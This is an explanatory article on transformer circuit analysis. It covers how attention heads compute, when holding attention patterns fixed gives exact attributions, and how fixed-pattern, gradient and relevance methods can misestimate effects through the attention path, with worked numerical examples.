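# Holding attention patterns fixed in transformer circuit analysis: when it works and when attention must be modelled

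## What does an attention head compute?

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and an attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and internal activity. Heads are convenient to study because each one produces a table of numbers showing how much every position in the text draws on each earlier one. Researchers often record that table on one prompt, treat it as constant, and study only the information the head carries. To judge when this shortcut is safe, we need to know what the table is and where its numbers come from.

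### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. Every layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result back to it, so at any depth this vector is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and a lot of later work has adopted their account. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

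The layers are of two types, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron), which normally alternate. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, and only attention layers move information between positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

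Because W_U is linear and the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) gives the full decomposition. The decomposition gives a definite meaning to statements such as "this head adds 1 to the logit of *Mary*".

Most transformers, however, normalise the stream before each layer uses it, and the normalising factor depends on the vector itself, so the computation is no longer linear. Ferrando and colleagues note that normalisation becomes linear, apart from a constant offset, if one treats its standard deviation as a constant. Elhage and colleagues fold everything in the normalisation except the normalising factor into the neighbouring weights, and they also drop bias terms. These two simplifications make the arithmetic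 of a head short.

### One head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. We consider one head and one position i, called the query position, and write x_j for the residual stream vector at position j.

1. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q_i, and multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key, k_j. Queries and keys are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 entries.
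2. The dot product of q_i and k_j is the attention score s_ij. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the original transformer paper, also divides each score by the square root of the key's length, a constant that one can absorb into W_Q.
3. A causal mask removes every score with j greater than i. The model has to predict the next token, so no position may draw on later ones.
4. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1.
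5. The head multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V to get a value, v_j, and adds up the values in proportion to their weights.
6. A last matrix, W_O, maps this sum back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position i.

The softmax in step 4 is

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im),

where m runs over all the positions that the mask allows. Row i of the attention pattern A therefore holds the weights for query position i. Two properties of the formula matter a good deal later. Adding the same number to every score in a row changes nothing, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. And the weights compete: if one score rises while the others stay put, every other weight in the row falls, although nothing about those other positions has changed. The first property is also why a score means little by itself.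 Elhage and colleagues point out that the numbers are not comparable between different queries, and that no single way of normalising them is clearly right.

Steps 5 and 6 involve only multiplication and addition, so they collapse into one line. Write W_OV for the product W_O W_V. The head's output at position i is then

o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

Steps 1 and 2 collapse in the same way. With W_QK for the product W_Q^T W_K, and x for the table whose columns are the vectors x_j, the whole pattern is

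A = softmax(x^T W_QK x),

with the mask understood and the scaling omitted.

The two matrices in the output equation act on different sides of the table x. The pattern A mixes positions. It sets how much of each column goes into the new one, with the same weight for every entry in a column. W_OV transforms each column separately. Transforming each vector and then averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging first and transforming once. Elhage and colleagues express this by writing the head as a tensor product, A ⊗ W_OV, applied to x.

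Nobody runs a model in this form, because W_OV and W_QK are large matrices and computing with the short queries, keys and values takes much less computation. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the stream typically has 768 dimensions and a head has 64, so W_OV is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64. A head can therefore use only a small part of what the stream contains and write to only a small part of the stream.

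The output equation is linear in x when A is held fixed, but A is itself a function of x. The vectors enter a head three times, as queries, keys and values, and only the value route is linear. A change to x_j can alter the output through the vector that the head moves (the value path), the weights with which the head moves it (the pattern path), or both.

### Two circuits, and how heads feed one another

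Elhage and colleagues named the two halves of a head the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit, given by W_QK, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, given by W_OV, determines what the head adds to the stream once it attends there. In a model with a single attention layer, multiplying in the embedding and unembedding matrices turns each circuit into a table over pairs of tokens. The expanded QK table lists how strongly one token attends to another, and the expanded OV table lists how attending to a token changes each logit.

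A head's OV circuit can work while its QK circuit fails to pick out the right token. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLP layers on sequences containing two names, one of which appears twice. The task is to predict the name that appears once, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is *Mary*. A model with one layer and one head failed. Its OV circuit worked, since attending to a name raised that name's logit, but its QK circuit spread attention almost evenly, so the model gave each name a probability of about one half. Examining only this model's OV circuit would not have revealed the failure. With a second head in the same layer, accuracy reached 100%.

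In deeper models the vectors that a head works on already contain the outputs of earlier heads, and the earlier output can enter by any of the three routes:

- Q-composition occurs when an earlier head's output feeds a later head's queries.
- K-composition occurs when an earlier head's output feeds a later head's keys.
- V-composition occurs when an earlier head's output feeds a later head's values.

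Two heads joined by V-composition act like a third head, whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For instance, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head reads from two tokens back. Q- and K-composition cannot be simplified this way, because the earlier head changes the later head's scores and therefore where it attends. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, depend on K-composition.

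### Features

To say what a head moves, we need names for what the list of numbers x_j contains. The usual unit is the feature, a direction in a model's activations that is found by a trained dictionary, is active on few inputs and often has a nameable meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in the small model GPT-2 that responds to the endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". The replacement is only approximate. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared designs on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the best still left 27% of the variance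 in MLP outputs unexplained. Not every feature is a settled fact about the model, either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features nearly duplicate single MLP neurons, while the rest vary more from one training run to the next.

### A forward pass with two sources

Suppose a head at some query position attends to two earlier positions, source 1 and source 2, and every other score in the row is low enough to give negligible weight. Let the query be (ln 3, 0) and their keys be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products give scores of ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. Exponentiating gives 3 and 1, which sum to 4, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

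The head's effect on one token's logit depends on the dot products of that token's row of W_U with W_OV x_1 and W_OV x_2. If these are 2 and −2, putting all the attention weight on source 1 would raise the logit by 2, and putting it all on source 2 would lower the logit by 2. The head adds the sum of the two values, each weighted by the attention on its source.

| | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Effect on the logit at full attention | Contribution |
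|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | ln 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Head's total | | | 1 | | 1 |

The total of 1 depends on both circuits. If the two scores had been equal, the same values would have cancelled and the head would have added nothing. If both sources had carried a value of 2, the head would have added 2 regardless of the scores.

A plot of this head's attention pattern would show the weights 0.75 and 0.25, but not what in x_1 and in the query position's own vector produced a score of ln 3, or what change to the prompt would alter that score. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) nevertheless calls the QK circuit "already legible", because one can plot an attention pattern and read it, and treats the OV circuit as the opaque half. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) observes that earlier methods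 for tracing circuits of features treated attention as a constant, which leaves the scores unexplained. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) aims to explain the patterns themselves through features.

Circuit analysis therefore involves two separate questions about a head: what it moves, and why it moves that from those positions. What it moves depends on W_OV and the features present at the source positions, which account for the 2 and the −2 in the example. Why it moves that from those positions depends on W_QK and the features at both the query and the source. It also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because softmax normalises the weights across positions.

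## What can be analysed once the attention pattern is held fixed?

If we leave aside for now why a head attends where it does, we can calculate the rest of an attention layer exactly. Elhage and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment in which we run the same model on the same text twice. In the first run, the model works normally and we record every head's attention pattern. In the second, we skip the queries, keys and softmax and give each head its recorded pattern.

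The second run produces the same logits as the first, since every head uses the weights it would have computed. If we ignore layer normalisation, the attention patterns are the only nonlinear part of an attention-only model, so holding them fixed makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

Linearity has a practical meaning here. Write t_j for the token at position j, as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Each logit is then a sum with one contribution from each token in the text, and no contribution depends on what the other tokens are. (In the models of Elhage and colleagues, information about position enters only the queries and keys, so the recorded patterns already contain it. A model that adds position vectors to the residual stream has some extra terms, which are constant for a given position.)

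With the attention weights fixed, the head's output in the two-source example splits exactly into 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 from source 1 and 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5 from source 2. If we did not fix the weights, the split would be ambiguous, because the key at source 1 also affects the weight on source 2 through the softmax. One could then argue that source 1 is partly responsible for the −0.5.

### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

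A one-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, adds the outputs of its heads to the stream, and applies the unembedding. With fixed patterns we can multiply these steps out. The logits at position i are

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j,

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. Each term follows one route from a token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion.

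The term W_U W_E t_i is the direct path, which takes the current token straight from embedding to unembedding. It involves no other token, so it can at most capture which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama".

In the head terms, the pattern supplies a single number, A^h_ij, for each pair of positions. This number multiplies the expanded OV table, which depends only on the model's weights. A source token therefore has the same effect on the logits, per unit of attention, whichever token attends to it. This restriction causes errors that Elhage and colleagues found by inspecting the weights. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because no part of the head depends on all three words together. The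 current word, "in" or "at", affects how much the head attends to "keep", but what the head predicts once it attends depends on "keep" alone.

An exact expansion can be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the OV table of one head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody could keep all of it in mind. Single entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already attends to that token and has the same effect.

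### Two layers and virtual heads

By the time a second-layer head reads the stream, the first layer has added to it. Consider one first-layer head, with pattern A1 and matrix W_OV1, and one second-layer head, with pattern A2 and matrix W_OV2. The vector at position j is now the embedding x_j plus the first head's output there, which is Σ_k A1_jk W_OV1 x_k. Substituting this into the second head's output at position i gives

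Σ_j A2_ij W_OV2 x_j + Σ_k (Σ_j A2_ij A1_jk) W_OV2 W_OV1 x_k.

The part with W_OV2 alone is what the second head moves from the plain embeddings. The rest is V-composition, where the first head moves information from k to j and the second head moves it from j to i. The expression in brackets sums the weights of these two-step paths from k to i over every j, which gives the (i, k) entry of the matrix product A2A1. So this part is the output of the virtual attention head with pattern A2A1 and matrix W_OV2 W_OV1. Like an attention pattern, A2A1 has no negative entries, and each of its rows sums to 1. The derivation works only because both patterns are constants.

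We can use the virtual head to split the 1.5 in the example further. Suppose the effect of 2 at source 1 consists of 0.5 from the token's own embedding and 1.5 from the output of an earlier head. Suppose also that the earlier head produced this 1.5 by giving weight 0.6 to a token whose effect through both heads would be 2.5 at full attention. The virtual head gives that token a weight of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the token contributes 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.125 to the logit. The embedding at source 1 contributes the remaining 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

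The logits of a two-layer model are therefore a sum of the direct path, one term for each head, and one term for each pairing of a first-layer head with a second-layer head. With 12 heads per layer, this comes to 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. A model with H heads in each of L layers has (1 + H)^L terms, so a ten-layer model with 12 heads per layer has about 138 billion.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary head may be too large for a small job such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense, because it has only one attention pattern and moves dozens of dimensions. Virtual heads might suit such jobs better, since they are far more numerous and can combine simple patterns into more abstract ones, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues also often see heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because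 virtual heads already do that. These ideas are speculative, but one can measure how much a given model gains from its virtual heads.

### Measuring the contribution of longer paths

Researchers usually test how much a component matters by setting its activation to zero and checking the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. A virtual head exists only as a term in the expanded equations, so it has no activation to set to zero. Running the model in its expanded form would be extremely slow, so Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a chosen length at once. A path's length, or order, is the number of heads it passes through, so the direct path has order 0.

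1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save the output of each head, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The stream then contains only the embeddings, and the logits come from the direct path alone. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Add to the stream the outputs that the heads produced in step 2, and save their new outputs. In step 2 the heads read plain embeddings, so the logits now contain all paths of orders 0 and 1. Record the loss.
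4. Repeat step 3, each time adding the outputs from the run before. Each repetition lets in paths that are one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the gain from paths of that order. In a two-layer model, the procedure ends after order 2 because that run recovers the original model. The number of runs grows linearly with the length of the longest path. Although the logits are a sum over paths, the loss is not a linear function of the logits. The figure for order 2 is therefore the gain from adding virtual heads to the direct path and the single heads, and adding the paths in a different sequence could give different figures.

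Elhage and colleagues found that the second-order terms reduced the loss only a little in the two-layer model they studied. They concluded that they should focus on the direct path and individual heads to understand this model's output. After a further split by layer, they focused on the second-layer heads.

The test was meant to check an earlier comparison of the heads' weight matrices, which had shown no significant V-composition. Elhage and colleagues later found a programming error in that comparison, and the corrected version shows more composition between heads than they first reported. The error affected only the diagram of that comparison, so the test's loss measurements are still valid, and they now seem the better evidence that V-composition matters little in this model. But they come from one small model without MLP layers, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter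 more in larger models.

The result also doesn't measure Q- or K-composition. Every run after the first reuses the attention patterns from the first run, in which every head could influence every later head. Those patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, and removing a head's output from the stream afterwards doesn't remove them. For instance, where an induction head attends depends on the output of an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Step 2 removes the earlier head's output from the stream, but the induction head still attends to the same position. In step 3 the induction head's contribution counts as a path of order 1, although it depends on both heads. So the test can show that single heads move nearly all of the information, even when many of them depend on other heads for where they attend. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the algorithm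 could isolate Q- or K-composition instead.

### Models with MLP layers

Fixing the attention patterns does not make the MLP layers linear, and these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues observe that in a one-layer transformer, the same expansion still expresses the input to each MLP neuron as a sum of paths, with the neuron's input weights in place of W_U. The expansion cannot continue through the neuron's nonlinear function, and stopping at the neuron's input explains little because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

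Transcoders make it possible to extend the linear analysis across MLP layers. Each transcoder feature computes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, called its pre-activation. If the pre-activation exceeds a threshold, the feature is active and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. The nonlinearity is inside the feature, so the path from one feature to the next is linear as long as the attention patterns stay fixed.

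*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also builds graphs on this basis, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. It uses sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, and transcoders for the MLP layers. The paper proves that any node's activation equals the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting nodes, which are the embedding features, the position embedding and the reconstruction errors.

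One of their cases is a feature that is active inside square brackets. At three successive positions in a test string with nested brackets, an earlier feature for the opening bracket supplied 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of its activation. The contributions sum exactly to the activation, so one share can exceed 100% when others are negative, like the −0.5 in our example. Here the negative contributions came mostly from a feature for the closing bracket, and the 314.2% share was at a token just after an inner bracket closed. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution passed through a single attention head.

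In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They first replaced all the MLP layers with the transcoder and let attention run normally. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version of this replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

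That match is too loose to explain a particular output, so a local replacement model is built for each prompt. It uses the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on that prompt. The denominators are held fixed because layer normalisation would otherwise reintroduce the nonlinearity. At every position and layer, the local model also adds an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. All its activations and logits therefore match the original model's exactly on that one prompt.

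An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

E_st = a_s Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ d_sℓ).

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and d_sℓ is the decoder vector it uses to write to the stream at layer ℓ. The sum runs over the layers from the source up to the one just before the target. The matrix J_ℓ carries a vector from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer, and e_t is the encoder vector the target feature uses to read the stream. The edge measures how much of the source's output, after passing along every linear route to the target, is in the direction to which the target responds.

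J_ℓ again contains the path expansion, which is a sum over all routes through the layers in between. Each route is a product of steps. A step that stays at one position leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by A_ij W_OV (with constant factors for the normalisation). Suppose a feature at source 1 has activation 3, and one unit of it would add 0.4 to the target's pre-activation if the head attended only to source 1. With the recorded attention weight of 0.75, the route through this head contributes 3 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9 to the edge.

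In practice, nobody lists the routes, because software for training neural networks can compute the derivative of any quantity with respect to any earlier one by working backwards through the model. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant during this computation. Ameisen and colleagues put stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. The derivative of a target's pre-activation with respect to a source's activation is then exactly the sum over ℓ in the formula, and one backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges. Because no nonlinearity remains between features, each feature's pre-activation equals the sum of its incoming edges.

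Holding attention patterns fixed remains the usual practice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied the same algorithm to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to test whether a model represents a word before it writes the words that lead up to it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model has active features for *accountant*, with edges to features that promote "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen treat the attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants and describe the resulting effects as exact, conditional on those two quantities. They add that ignoring what shapes the patterns is "often useful in practice". That seems reasonable here, because the *accountant* features are active at the position where the model predicts the article, so they can influence the article without information moving between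 positions.

The method is also popular because it is fast. Hanna and Ameisen built a graph in seconds for the smallest model and in a minute or two for the largest. Their software, *circuit-tracer*, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released in 2025, includes transcoders for open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The largest of these models has 27 billion parameters.

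### Exact on one prompt

On the recorded prompt, the decomposition is exact by construction. This exactness means more in an attention-only model, where every term is a product of the model's own weights and patterns, than in a model with MLP layers, where the sum includes error terms. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so wherever one accounts for much of the effect, that part of the effect cannot be traced further back. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that a transcoder may compute an MLP layer's output differently from the layer itself, so identical outputs do not guarantee identical mechanisms.

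An analysis that is exact on one prompt may not hold on another, which has its own attention patterns, normalisation denominators, active features and errors. An edge that was large on the first prompt may shrink or disappear on the second. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. We need experiments to find out how fast the match worsens when we change a feature or a token.

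If the source and target of an edge are at the same position, the source can reach the target through the residual stream without passing through any head, and the weight of that route is the same on every prompt. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues examined these constant weights between features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 prompts, and they could interpret most of the connections. But the constant weights leave out everything that heads move. That part of an edge scales with the attention weights, so we can't predict it on a new prompt without knowing where the heads will attend.

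The decomposition does not explain the pattern either. In the two-source example, the split into 1.5 and −0.5 would be the same whether the higher score came from a matching token, the distance between the positions or the output of an earlier head.

In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, an 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters, but "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph cannot record. A small edge can mean either that a word does not matter or that it matters through the attention patterns. Ge and colleagues therefore add another stage. After tracing an output through the fixed patterns, they pick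 out the heads that carried most of the effect and trace those heads' attention scores separately.

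## How far can a fixed pattern mispredict the effect of a change?

With fixed patterns, the contributions to a head's output add up exactly, so each one equals the amount the output would lose if its source were removed and attention stayed the same. In the running model, removing a source can also change the attention pattern, and the output may then change by more than the contribution, by less, or in the opposite direction.

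### The value path and the pattern path

Take one head at one query position, with weight A_j and score s_j for source j. Let v_j now stand for W_OV x_j, which is what the head would add to the stream if all its attention were on source j. The output is o = Σ_j A_j v_j, and a small change in the inputs changes it by

do = Σ_j A_j dv_j + Σ_j v_j dA_j.

The first sum is the value path and the second is the pattern path. To work out the second, we need the derivative of the softmax. When s_j rises slightly, A_j rises at the rate A_j(1 − A_j), and every other weight A_m falls at the rate A_j A_m. Multiplying each rate by the value at its position and adding gives

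∂o/∂s_j = A_j v_j − A_j Σ_m A_m v_m = A_j (v_j − o).

Raising a score therefore pulls the output towards the value at that source. The pull is weak if the source has little weight, and also if its value is already close to the output. The full derivative is

do = Σ_j A_j dv_j + Σ_j A_j (v_j − o) ds_j.

The scores depend on the query q and the keys k_j, so ds_j = dq·k_j + q·dk_j. A change at the query position can alter every score in the row, while a change at source position j alters only the score s_j and the value v_j. A fixed-pattern analysis includes the effect of changes in the values but omits the effect of changes in the scores.

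Removing a word or a feature is rarely a small change, so it helps to have an exact version. Write A'_j and v'_j for the weights and values afterwards. The output changes by

Σ_j A_j (v'_j − v_j) + Σ_j (A'_j − A_j) v'_j.

The first sum is what a fixed-pattern analysis predicts, so the second is its error. Because the weights add up to 1 before and after the change, the error depends only on attention that moves from some positions to others. For a single logit, the error is at most the share of attention that moves, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest values. If the values differ widely, moving even a small share of attention can cause a large error. This limit applies only to one head's own contribution, and later heads that read the changed stream can add more errors.

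### Removing a feature in the two-source example

In the running example, the two sources have scores of ln 3 and 0, and the head adds 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1 to the logit.

Suppose a single feature at the query position supplies the whole query, and therefore the score of ln 3. Without it, both scores are 0 and both weights are 0.5, so the two values cancel and the output falls from 1 to 0. With fixed weights we would predict no change, because the query affects the output only through the weights. We would make the same prediction for any query-side feature, unless the head also attends to the query position and moves the feature from there as part of a value.

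Now suppose the query stays as it is, and a feature at source 1 supplies both the score of ln 3 and the value of 2. If we remove the feature but keep the weights, the output is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5, a fall of 1.5. If we also recompute the weights, the output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1, a fall of 2. The two results differ by 0.5 because recomputing moves a quarter of the attention from source 1, where the value is now 0, to source 2, where it is −2.

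A fixed pattern can even get the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose the feature still supplies the score but contributes −0.4 to the value, while other features contribute 2.4, for a total of 2. With fixed weights, removing the feature should raise the output by 0.3. The output actually falls by 0.8, because the shift in attention lowers it more than the higher value raises it.

One fix is to let the gradient pass through the softmax. The estimated effect of removing a score is then the derivative with respect to that score multiplied by the change in the score. For the query-side feature, the derivative is 0.75 × (2 − 1) = 0.75, so the estimate is 0.75 × (−1.10), or about −0.82. The true change is −1, so this is much closer than an estimate of zero. For the feature that supplies both score and value, the estimate is −1.5 − 0.82 = −2.32, which is too large because the gradient is computed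 with source 1 still holding its old value.

The repair fails when the head puts nearly all its attention on one source. If the query-side feature supplies a score of ln 999, or about 6.9, source 1 has a weight of 0.999 and the output is 1.996. The derivative is now only 0.999 × (2 − 1.996), or about 0.004, so the estimated effect of removing the score is about −0.03. The true effect is about −2, because removing the score still leaves the two sources with equal weights.

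| What we remove | Prediction with fixed weights | Prediction with the gradient through softmax | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-side feature that supplies a score of ln 3 | 0 | −0.82 | −1 |
| Feature at source 1 that supplies its value and a score of ln 3 | −1.5 | −2.32 | −2 |
| Query-side feature that supplies a score of ln 999 | 0 | −0.03 | −2.00 |

This flattening is known as saturation. As the score falls from ln 999 to ln 9, a drop of 4.7, the output falls only from 1.996 to 1.6. The remaining drop of 2.2 takes the output to 0. A gradient describes the slope at the starting point, where the output barely changes, so restoring the gradient does not by itself restore the pattern path. Saturation also occurs at low weights. A source with a weight of 0.001 has a derivative near zero, although a large enough rise in its score would give it nearly all the attention.

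### Recomputing the attention weights

Activation patching measures an effect directly. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a single activation with the one from a reference prompt, and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every activation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with a linear estimate, multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output measure. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all activations. Unlike an attribution graph, it includes the softmax in the gradient.

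Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate misses many important queries and keys, and they attribute much of this to saturation. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of its score, which is nearly flat at both ends. In Pythia-12B, they patched activations from a prompt about Beijing and China into one about Barcelona and Spain, then compared the estimated effects with the true ones. Many of the effects that the method badly underestimated came from queries and keys that could shift a lot of attention.

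Their correction recomputes the weights exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on. If L is the output measure, the estimate for a query is

Σ_j (A'_j − A_j) ∂L/∂A_j,

where A'_j are the weights with the new query in place. For a key, one adds up the same expression over all the query positions that can attend to it. In the saturated example, the gradients with respect to the weights are simply the values, 2 and −2. Both weights become 0.5, so the estimate is −0.499 × 2 + 0.499 × (−2) = −1.996, which is the true change. Covering all queries and keys this way takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement for attention activations came from this correction. Kramár and colleagues also addressed a separate problem, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel and a small error in one of them hides the component.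 That problem can arise without any saturated attention.

The correction still uses a linear approximation for everything after the attention weights. If a change in one head's output shifts a later head's attention, the estimate again depends on a gradient through the later head's softmax, which may be saturated. The method also patches queries, keys and values separately. For the feature that supplies both the value and the score of source 1, patching the key alone gives −1 and patching the value alone gives −1.5. These sum to −2.5, but removing the feature changes the output by −2. Measuring the effect of a whole feature therefore requires changing its key and value together.

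Kramár and colleagues treat missed components as worse than false alarms. In their workflow, they actually patch the highest-ranked components, which exposes the false alarms, but they never test components with low estimates. Similarly, a researcher who tests only the large edges of an attribution graph never tests an input that acts only by changing the attention pattern.

### Relevance methods

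Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, giving each input to a layer a share in proportion to its contribution. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a purely linear network these shares equal the effects of removing the inputs. An attention head is harder to handle because it multiplies attention weights by values and both depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing the credit between them.

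*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main choices. One, proposed by Ali and colleagues in 2022, is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in each normalisation layer as constants. This gives all the credit to the values and none to the queries and keys. Attribution graphs use the same simplification, so both methods give zero credit to a feature that only contributes to attention scores.

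Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give half the credit to the weights and half to the values. The weights' half goes back through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys. If R stands for the credit assigned to a quantity, the softmax step is

R(s_j) = s_j (R(A_j) − A_j Σ_m R(A_m)).

Arras and colleagues note that this amounts to multiplying each score by its gradient, so it should fail under saturation in the same way. In the example, when the score of source 1 is ln 3, the head's output of 1 gives the two weights credits of 0.75 and −0.25, and the softmax step assigns the score ln 3 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5), or about 0.41. When the score is ln 999, it gets a credit of only about 0.014 out of an output of 1.996, although setting the score to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

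The two weights had a credit of 0.998 between them, but this second calculation passes only 0.014 to the scores. The rest is lost because the calculation uses a straight line to approximate a saturated curve. Arras and colleagues justify such losses by noting that a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all the scores are zero, so it has a kind of built-in bias, which may absorb some credit. That can't explain the loss here, because with all scores at zero the head would add nothing to the logit, so the default weights should get no credit for the output.

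You and colleagues tested whether constant attention weights or *AttnLRP* better predicts the effect of removing a token. They trained BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, to classify texts from two datasets of film reviews. They then removed each token in turn, measured the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with the credit each method gave the tokens. On the short texts of SST, the average correlation was 0.52 with constant weights and 0.22 with *AttnLRP*. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were practically equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

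This result is surprising at first because BERT recomputes its patterns after each removal. The true effects therefore include the pattern path, yet the method that omits this path comes closer to them. Evidently, estimating a term badly can cause more error than leaving it out. You et al. attribute much of the error to the softmax step. When they switched to constant weights in one layer at a time, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST.

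The comparison doesn't isolate the softmax, though, because *AttnLRP* also halves the credit of the values. You et al. show how arbitrary such halving can be with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, halving at each step gives the three factors credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. In both orders, setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24. They also built two small image classifiers that compute the same function in a different order, and *AttnLRP*'s credits for the two correlated at only 0.79.

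On a different measure, which removes tokens in order of their credit and tracks how quickly the prediction degrades, *AttnLRP* did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). The comparison also depends on what "removing a token" means, because a method can agree with the effect of one kind of removal and not another. You et al. mask the token, so no head can attend to it and its weight goes to other tokens. In the example with a score of ln 3, masking source 1 would send all the attention to source 2 and lower the output by 3. Removing only the feature that supplies the score and value of source 1 would lower it by 2.

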